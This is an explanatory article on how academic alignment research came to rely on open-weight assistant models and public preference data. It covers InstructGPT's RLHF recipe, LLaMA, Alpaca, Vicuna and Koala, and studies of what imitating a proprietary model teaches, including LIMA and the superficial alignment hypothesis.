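# Open-Weight Assistant Models and Public Preference Datasets in Academic Alignment Research

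## Why did alignment researchers need assistant models of their own?

Open-weight assistant models are language models that follow instructions and hold a conversation, and whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and retrain. Public preference datasets are collections of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Since 2023, much alignment research at universities and small institutes has used these models and datasets together. Before then, the best assistants belonged to a few companies, and outsiders could study them mainly by sending them questions.

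### From base model to assistant

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A model trained only to do this is called a base model. It continues text and has no particular tendency to respond to a user. In an example from Lambert (2026), *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with the name George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model built on the same base, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

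Post-training is everything that happens between those two models. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT in three steps, which they described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Later researchers copied, simplified or disputed this recipe.

The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but every request in the training text is now followed by a reply.

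In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt instead of writing answers themselves. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes how the Apollo program "culminated" in a landing, and the other describes people who built a special rocket. Most people would immediately pick the second, even though few could write a general rule for scoring such answers.

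OpenAI's substitute for the missing rule was a reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give any answer a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 7 is meaningless without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the human's choice. This value is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when the rejected answer does,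 so most of the correction comes from pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximised, leaving aside an optional term that mixes in ordinary pretraining text, was

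r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y given x) / π_SFT(y given x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_SFT the model from the first step. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, with β setting its strength. It is there because a reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a model that chases the score without restraint will find text that the reward model overrates. The whole procedure has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (Many open recipes later replaced its last two steps with direct preference optimization, DPO, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.)

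The contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But two contractors judging the same answers agreed only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller, for reasons of cost. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. Ouyang and colleagues write that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group working under OpenAI's instructions, rather than to human values at large.

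Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. Training the SFT model took another 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, which together is less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3. A well-equipped university could manage the post-training, but not the training of the base model.

### The assistant as a laboratory

A few months before InstructGPT, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that a general assistant was worth building for the experiments it allowed. They observed that most alignment work until then had dealt with specialised systems, with one technique on one sub-problem, or with theory. That had been excusable while no broadly capable AI existed to study, but it no longer was once large language models were available.

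"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" argued for studying assistants because they are general. An assistant accepts any text, so it can fail in many ways, and researchers can look for failures that a narrow task would never reveal. A shared general setting also lets them compare techniques and find out whether one that needs few resources works as well as one that needs many. The paper proposed judging an assistant by whether it is helpful, honest and harmless, but conceded that these terms are ambiguous and sometimes conflict.

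"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" tested several interventions on a family of models of one design, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The simplest was a prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, placed before whatever the user asked. The paper also compared models trained only on good examples with models trained to tell better examples from worse. Learning from comparisons did clearly better where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer simply passes or fails, as with code under test. The prompt's effect depended on model size. It made the small models worse at writing code and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models somewhat better. Researchers working with a single model could not have noticed this difference, and a group with only small models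 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones.

Very capable systems may pose different kinds of problems, which experiments on present assistants would miss. Askell and colleagues share this worry but argue that an aligned baseline at current capability is still the best place to start, and that persistent failure even there would be informative. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their approach does not address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, and defend it for its quick feedback on what works. These replies do not show that lessons from today's assistants carry over to more capable systems, only that the alternative was to have no experiments of this kind.

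Another complaint is about how developers define alignment. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model series from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It found that all six still define alignment by helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, and seldom specify which goal should take priority when they conflict. Chalkidis calls this stagnation, though it has at least one benefit for experimenters, because results from different laboratories refer to roughly the same goals.

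Anthropic shared its prompt and about two hundred test comparisons, and later human preference data, but kept the models private.

### What a paid interface leaves out of reach

Outside researchers could pay to use a company's model through an interface that lets a program send text to the model and receive text back. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. It distinguishes this from white-box access, which adds the weights, the internal activity and the ability to retrain the model, and from "outside-the-box" access, which covers data, code and documentation. The paper is about auditing commercial systems, but scientists face the same limits it lists.

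The most serious limitation of renting access to a model is that researchers cannot freely retrain it. Most alignment proposals concern training, and the natural way to test one is to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the proposal is applied. As a substitute, OpenAI has offered a fine-tuning service, in which customers supply examples and the company trains the model on its own machines and keeps the result. OpenAI closed the service in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027.

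Researchers who can only use a model through a company's API cannot read its activations, the numbers passed between its layers as it processes a prompt. Without these, they cannot look for the internal mechanism behind a behaviour or check whether a model that answers harmlessly still has a harmful capability. They also cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot tell whether the model reasoned its way to a correct test answer or had seen the question in training. Without earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, they cannot determine whether a fault arose in the base model, in supervised fine-tuning or in RLHF.

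Researchers also cannot exactly repeat an experiment on a company's model once the company withdraws it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers with Codex in their abstracts, and *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) puts the number of affected papers at a hundred or more. After protests, the company let researchers apply for continued access for a limited, unstated period. AI Snake Oil explained that switching to a successor model does not solve the problem, because if a result fails to reappear, researchers cannot tell whether the cause is the change of model or a flaw in the original paper. Notice periods have since grown to six months for most models, but OpenAI still withdraws them. Its *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as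 the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on which many published experiments depend.

Renting access to a company's model does have an advantage over studying a stand-in. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that querying a system yields concrete evidence about that very system, whatever its inner workings. Casper and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which outsiders can run any procedure on a company's model but cannot copy its parameters. This arrangement would meet most of the needs above, but they report that in early 2024 the outside audits companies had permitted still consisted mainly of black-box queries.

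### Open-weight and fully open models

Downloadable weights remove only some of these obstacles. A researcher can retrain an open-weight model, read and alter its activations, and keep the file, so the same experiment is possible ten years later. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) records the exact snapshot of every model it uses, so any reader can fetch the identical files. Open weights do not include the model's history, however, and most developers have published neither the training data nor the earlier checkpoints.

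A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, calls this whole record the "model flow" and lists Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other fully open models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent one, with checkpoints from every stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

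The extra material permits experiments about causes and timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which abilities appear during pretraining. It needed about twenty checkpoints from each model, so it could use only families such as Olmo, LLM360 and Pythia, whose developers had released them. Access to the training data matters just as much for studying what post-training adds. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if a model's earlier training included test questions, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards can raise its scores as much as learning with correct ones. Such contamination is hard to rule out in an open-weight model whose training data is secret, but for Olmo 3, Ettinger's team could search the training text and remove the overlap.

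Many releases fall between the two categories. *Answering in the User's Variety* compares successive stages of post-training in Olmo, Tülu and Zephyr models. For Zephyr, it uses the base model, the version after SFT and the version after DPO. Such comparisons are enough to locate the stage at which a behaviour changes. But Zephyr was built on a base model from Mistral, and Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1, and neither company has released its pretraining data, so researchers can't trace a behaviour already present in the base model to the data behind it.

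Full openness is expensive, which is one reason it is rare. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, which would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. This estimate leaves out research ideas that might have lengthened the schedule. About 47 of those days went into training the base model. Most academic groups have therefore started from weights that someone else paid to train.

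### The release of LLaMA

In early 2023, researchers had few models to start from. They could download base models such as OPT, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM, but in *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) judged none of them competitive with the best closed models. Meta announced the team's own family of models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The team had trained small models on far more text than usual, at least a trillion tokens each, which raises the cost of training but makes the finished model cheaper to run. The 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and ran on a single graphics processor.

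Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as a remedy for restricted access, which the company said had hindered work on bias, toxicity and false statements. Meta still licensed the model only for non-commercial research and granted access case by case to those who applied. James Vincent reported on 8 March 2023 that the model had leaked online less than two weeks after the announcement.

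LLaMA was open-weight but not fully open. Touvron and colleagues listed their data sources, all of them public, but Meta released neither the assembled dataset nor the intermediate checkpoints. LLaMA was also only a base model. *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford, described one of the first assistants built on it. The paper named two things an academic group needed to make an instruction-following model on its own budget: a strong base model and good examples of instructions with answers. Meta had supplied the base model, but OpenAI had paid some forty contractors for its examples, and no university laboratory had a comparable staff.

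## How were Alpaca and Vicuna built?

In March 2023, two academic teams turned LLaMA into assistants for a few hundred dollars each, without paying people to write example answers. Stanford's Alpaca team had an OpenAI model write both the requests and the answers. The Vicuna team, from Berkeley and four other universities, collected existing conversations between people and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's outputs is called imitation, and the model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher model.

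### Self-Instruct

The Stanford team adapted a method from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model writes its own training examples. Wang's team and their labmates wrote a pool of 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a sample answer. In every round, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had GPT-3 continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. The program discarded instructions that were worded too much like existing ones or were about images or graphs, and added the rest to the pool.

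For classification tasks, unlike other tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 choose the category first and then write an input to match. When it wrote the input first, most inputs belonged to one category. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it usually wrote correct sentences.

The procedure yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable and 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Even so, GPT-3 improved greatly after fine-tuning on them. Human raters found its answers acceptable only five percentage points less often than those of an early InstructGPT model. When Wang's team had a later InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, rewrite all the answers, the result improved by another 10%.

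### Alpaca's data and training

Taori and colleagues used text-davinci-003 to generate both the instructions and the answers in Alpaca's training data. OpenAI had trained that model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so Alpaca benefited indirectly from the work of contractors Stanford could not afford to hire.

Willison (2023) reproduces the prompt in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. The team used it to request a list of twenty varied tasks in English, each one or two sentences long. The tasks had to be possible for a text model, which excluded drawing a picture or waking the user at 5 p.m., and answers had to be under 100 words. Three of the 175 handwritten tasks opened the list, and text-davinci-003 continued from the fourth. The team also saved money by requesting many tasks at once, generating only one example per instruction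 and treating classification tasks like any others, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, or under a cent each.

Each training record has three fields. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, reprint several records from the dataset, including this one:

| Field | What it holds | In this record |
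|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The task | Complete the following sentence given the context: |
| Input | Optional material for the task | My grandmother always said, "An apple a day |
| Output | The answer from text-davinci-003 | Keeps doctor away." |

About 40% of Alpaca's training records include an input as well as an instruction and an output. The training code placed each record in a fixed template with a short introduction and a label for each part, and the model learned to produce the output that followed.

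Taori's team went through the data three times and adjusted the model after every 128 records, about 1,200 times in all. The first run took three hours on eight of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips and cost less than $100. Meta had needed 82,000 chip-hours to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the second assistant. Alpaca's 24 chip-hours were about 0.03% of that.

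Many of the records were poor. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT score all 52,002 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5, and only 9,229 reached 4.5. One rejected record contains a request for a company logo and no output. Another contains an instruction to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, and the answer begins "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." But the low pass rate exaggerates the number of errors. ChatGPT gave a sound comparison of commercial and investment banks only 4.0 for lack of detail.

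Chen's team trained LLaMA models on the 9,229 records alone, and these did better than models trained on the full dataset. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts and preferred the model trained on filtered data 63 times and the one trained on the full dataset 33 times, with 64 ties. However, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 with the filtered data and 40.9 with the full dataset.

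### Ninety wins against eighty-nine

In a blind evaluation, the five students on the Alpaca team compared the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. The prompts came from a test set that Wang's team had written for Self-Instruct, covering everyday uses such as email and social media. Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. Taori and colleagues said the result surprised them, and acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

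Alpaca won 50.3% of 179 comparisons with text-davinci-003. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 179), or about 3.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 43% to 58%. This is good evidence that these judges did not prefer text-davinci-003 two times out of three on prompts of this kind, but the sample is too small to distinguish equality from a moderate advantage for either model.

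The evaluation had other limits that more comparisons would not have fixed. The judges had built one of the two models. All the prompts were single requests, so the test did not cover longer conversations. The prompts also resembled Alpaca's training data, because both came out of the Self-Instruct project. LMSYS objected that good chatbots could handle the whole set, which made it hard for people to tell them apart. The team had also trained only one model of each size and, according to a copy of the model card hosted by Hack Liberty, did not know how much the results would vary between training runs.

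A larger test by the same Stanford group was less favourable to Alpaca. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Dubois, Li and colleagues, paid crowdworkers compared the two models on 805 instructions from five sources and preferred Alpaca 40.7% of the time. The new prompts and judges may account for part of the drop. LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning won only 6.5% of its comparisons in the same test, so fine-tuning greatly improved how people rated the answers. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's faculty authors, credited much of the performance to LLaMA in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), and called the base model "still a key bottleneck". Both can be true if the base model already had most of the ability and fine-tuning taught it to answer requests.

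Taori's team also reported that Alpaca produced toxic text and stereotypes and could write fluent misinformation. It often stated falsehoods, even compared with text-davinci-003. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which lost that status to Dodoma in 1974. Alpaca nearly tied with text-davinci-003 in preference despite this visible difference in accuracy. Its answers were also shorter than ChatGPT's. Taori and colleagues attributed this to the style of text-davinci-003, though the 100-word limit in their own prompt probably contributed.

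### Vicuna and the ShareGPT conversations

The Vicuna team, which later published as LMSYS, announced its 13-billion-parameter model on 30 March 2023. The training data came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. These conversations contained requests from actual users and often ran over many turns, while every Alpaca record stops after one answer. The team collected about 70,000 conversations, converted them from web pages to plain formatted text, and removed some that were inappropriate or low quality.

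LMSYS changed Alpaca's training code to handle long conversations. It calculated the training error only on the chatbot's turns, so that the model learned to write replies and not the users' questions. It also raised the maximum length of a training text from 512 to 2,048 tokens and split longer conversations into pieces. Longer texts need much more memory, so the team used two standard techniques to reduce memory use, one of which recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them.

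LMSYS described its dataset as forty times larger than Alpaca's. Since it had only about a third more items, nearly all the increase must come from longer items. Training took a day on eight A100s. The team rented spare cloud capacity, which is cheap because the provider can take it back at any moment, and used software that restarted the job after each interruption. This cut the cost from around $1,000 to $300, and the cost of a smaller 7-billion-parameter version from $500 to $140.

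Vicuna became famous for reaching "90%" of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. LMSYS had GPT-4 write questions in eight categories, such as role play, estimation and coding, and kept ten from each. For each question, GPT-4 received two chatbots' answers in a single prompt and scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

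| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Opponent's total as a share of Vicuna's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 74% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 83% |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 | 101% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 109% |

These totals show that a ratio of scores means little. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to LLaMA on more than 90% of the questions, yet by the same arithmetic LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's quality. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on its opponent, a wider spread than the 55 points between it and ChatGPT. The question-by-question results from the same test are more informative. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, so it rated ChatGPT's as better on the other 55%.

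LMSYS added a note to the 90% figure calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging coding and mathematics. It also reported that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics, could get facts wrong and might misidentify itself. Researchers soon began to study whether such models match their teacher and how far a judge like GPT-4 can be trusted.

Vicuna's developers published the weights and the code but said they had no plan to release the conversations, so other researchers could retrain the model but not search its training data. Vicuna versions also differ in their base model. Version 1.5 (August 2023) used Llama 2, according to a copy of the project's documentation at CERN, so results from different Vicuna papers are not always comparable.

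### Koala

A second Berkeley group built Koala for academic research (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023, *Koala*). They too started from LLaMA and ShareGPT, and removed repeated queries and non-English text from roughly 60,000 conversations, which left about half. They added the Alpaca data and a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT to the same questions, along with several public datasets in which people had compared two answers. Koala was trained on both the better and the worse answers, with a marker to distinguish them, and the prompt at test time included the marker for good answers. Training took six hours and typically cost under $100.

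About a hundred crowdworkers rated Koala as equal to or better than Alpaca on 70% of 180 real user queries. A comparison between two versions of Koala was more useful to other researchers. The version trained only on ChatGPT-derived data did slightly better than the one trained on the full dataset, though Geng and colleagues cautioned that the difference might not be significant. They also noticed that Koala stated falsehoods with great confidence, and suggested that small models may pick up the confident style of large ones before they become equally factual.

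### Licences and terms of use

All three models came with restrictions on their use. Meta's non-commercial licence for LLaMA also covered models made from it, and OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its services to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Taori's team restricted Alpaca to academic research, citing both rules and the lack of adequate safety measures. The team also put a non-commercial licence on the 52,000 records. LMSYS and Geng's team referred users of their demos to the terms of Meta and OpenAI, and to ShareGPT's privacy practices.

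It was unclear how far OpenAI's rule reached. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, told The Stanford Daily that no one had tested such a restriction in law.

Meta's licence caused a more immediate problem, because Alpaca's weights were LLaMA's weights with small changes. The Stanford team asked Meta for guidance and at first released only the data and code. Later it published a file containing Alpaca's value minus LLaMA's for every parameter. Users recover Alpaca by adding these differences to Meta's original weights, as Hugging Face's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* explains. The file is useless alone, so the team could share its work without distributing LLaMA. Koala's developers did the same, according to Hugging Face's *Koala*. In practice this gave Meta little protection, because LLaMA had already leaked.

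### The decision to release Alpaca

Taori and colleagues argued that academics had no accessible model close to text-davinci-003 on which to study falsehoods, stereotypes and toxic language. With a common model, dataset and codebase, different groups could run controlled experiments and compare the results. They proposed testing which properties of the base model and the instruction data matter, and what changes with scale.

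Alpaca's developers saw one main risk in publishing the recipe, which was that it would show people with bad intentions how easily they could build such a model. But they thought the same knowledge might also prompt a quick defence, especially from academics, who could now do deeper safety research. They also judged that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, weights and code added little risk, because the recipe was so simple. This second argument relies on the first to justify publishing the recipe.

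Alpaca's developers considered the public demo a separate danger, because it could spread harmful content and make spam, fraud and disinformation easier. They filtered its outputs with OpenAI's moderation service and added a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can often use to recognise a model's text. They acknowledged that anyone running their own copy could avoid both.

The Alpaca demo opened with the announcement on 13 March and closed on 21 March, with the team citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. By then, outsiders no longer needed the demo. Before the end of the month, Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, had published Alpaca-LoRA, a version that could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi computer. By 2 April, more than 2,400 people had copied the Alpaca code.

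## What does a model learn by imitating a proprietary assistant?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in May 2023, concluded that imitation copies a teacher's style but little of its ability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, who included members of the Berkeley group behind Koala, fine-tuned a series of models on ChatGPT's outputs. People rated these models as competitive with ChatGPT, but on standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics the models did no better than their base models. The first results for Alpaca and Vicuna, which came from less careful testing, had suggested that anyone with a few hundred dollars could copy most of a leading assistant's ability.

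### Broad and targeted imitation

Gudibande and colleagues tried imitating ChatGPT both across everything it does and on single tasks. For broad imitation, they gathered ChatGPT outputs that people had posted online: about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a public dataset of ChatGPT and human answers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord. For targeted imitation, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, and summarise 200,000 Reddit passages.

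The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The imitation data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, so the team could compare the effect of adding data with the effect of using a better base model.

About 70 crowdworkers judged the broad imitation models on 255 prompts. For each prompt, they compared an answer from ChatGPT with one from an imitation model, without knowing which was which. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided. The team left out coding prompts, which crowdworkers could not check reliably, and prompts that closely resembled the training data. The raters found about 70% of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Adding imitation data soon stopped raising this share, but using a larger base model did raise it. Using GPT-4 as the judge showed the same trends, though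 it preferred ChatGPT somewhat more often.

The team then ran four benchmarks: MMLU for academic knowledge, Natural Questions for facts, HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for grade-school mathematics. No amount of broad imitation data raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on any of them, and some scores fell. Larger base models did better on all four. GPT-2 differs from LLaMA in training text as well as size, so this comparison shows that a better base model helps but cannot isolate the effect of size.

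Targeted imitation worked much better:

| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

The Natural Questions column gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer. The summaries column gives ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. With 6,000 targeted examples, the 13-billion-parameter model gained 7 of the 11 points that separated it from ChatGPT on Natural Questions. Broad imitation used far more data and lowered its score by 5 points.

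Format may explain part of this contrast. An exact match usually requires an answer of a few words, and models trained on long conversations had learned to write at length. The targeted data contained only short answers, which ChatGPT had modelled on examples from the benchmark's own validation set. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge a tension between conversational training data and exact-match tests. But format cannot explain why broad imitation also failed to help on MMLU, where the team only checked which answer letter the model assigned the highest probability.

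The summaries fit the paper's conclusion less well, because broad imitation raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 6.6 points, almost as much as targeted imitation, which raised it by 7.1.

### What the imitation models copied

To find out why human judgments and benchmark results differed, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the 13-billion-parameter model's answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so they also compared two of them to get a rough upper limit on similarity.

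| Measure | LLaMA 13B | After 20M tokens | After 80M | After 150M | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
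| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

By 150 million tokens, the model used lists almost exactly as ChatGPT did. Most of the change came early, and the model had fully adopted the confident tone after the first 20 million tokens.

In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both answered a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE adjusts a system's behaviour according to the total reward that followed it, which is a noisy signal. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which reduces the noise by estimating how good each situation is. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an opening overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing summary, but its content was wrong. For instance, it stated that REINFORCE uses a separate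 critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. A crowdworker who has never studied reinforcement learning would see two well-organised, confident answers and have little reason to prefer the correct one.

The imitation models also picked up the caution in ChatGPT's style. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to elicit offensive continuations, the models became less toxic as the team added imitation data, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. For alignment research, this is an important exception to the disappointing results, because a model that politely refuses an abusive prompt has changed in the respect that matters, even if it has gained no new knowledge.

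### Why more imitation data did not help

Gudibande and colleagues argue that their results arise because a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and a modest amount of fine-tuning only teaches it to bring out what it already has. This is plausible given the difference in data size. Meta trained LLaMA on at least a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times the largest imitation dataset in the study.

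The same view implies that imitating a much stronger teacher could do harm. Suppose ChatGPT can correctly name the singer of an obscure song and the base model cannot. Training the base model to give the singer's name may teach it that fact, but it may also teach it to state a name whenever someone asks for one. The paper credits this argument to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and others. The argument is consistent with the confident errors in the actor-critic answer, but the experiments did not test it directly.

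The paper lists several confounds. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training data, which may have included benchmark questions and so inflated its scores, which the imitation models failed to match. The team used only supervised fine-tuning, although a teacher model can also supply preferences for RLHF. It also collected data by simple methods, and the models might have learned more from better-chosen examples.

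### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Also in May 2023, a team led by Meta researchers reached a similar view without using a teacher model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They made the requests as varied as possible but kept all the answers in the style of a helpful AI assistant.

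The experiment tested what Zhou and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which of its many learned formats to use with users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. In smaller experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, more varied prompts and better answers both helped, while more data of the same kind made little difference.

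LIMA supports the idea that people need few examples to turn a strong base model into a pleasant assistant. It is much weaker evidence about capabilities, because its main measure was human preference, which Gudibande's team found to be a poor guide to accuracy. Even if 1,000 examples are enough to produce good answers, a million might add abilities that the base model lacks.

Later tests support the hypothesis for style and contradict it for reasoning. In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning continues to improve with more data (reported in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, 2026). *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of an assistant's training that amounts to shallow changes in its choice of words, and added only this part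 to the base model. This was enough to remove toxic and harmful answers in the paper's tests, but it raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by only about 10 percentage points, to 14%, well short of the full assistant. Safety behaviour was therefore easier to add than mathematical ability, a split that resembles the one Gudibande and colleagues found.

Much of the disagreement arose because the word "superficial" was vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) instead measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. This program can be much shorter if it can call on a pretrained model, and the paper restates the hypothesis as the claim that the saving is very large for many tasks. It estimated these lengths for mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. Some pretrained models could be adapted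 to perform strongly with a few kilobytes, about a page or two of text. But reaching the best scores from pretraining checkpoints often took megabytes or even gigabytes, which post-training reduced to less than a kilobyte. On this account, pretraining makes a high score possible, and post-training lets a much shorter program reach it.

### Learning from written reasoning

The imitation data of early 2023 consisted mostly of finished answers from ChatGPT and rarely included the reasoning behind them. In June 2023, Microsoft researchers responded with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on several million answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They had prompted both models to explain their answers, for example by reasoning step by step. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about as high as ChatGPT. Orca was also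 trained on far more data than Vicuna, so the explanations were not the only difference between them.

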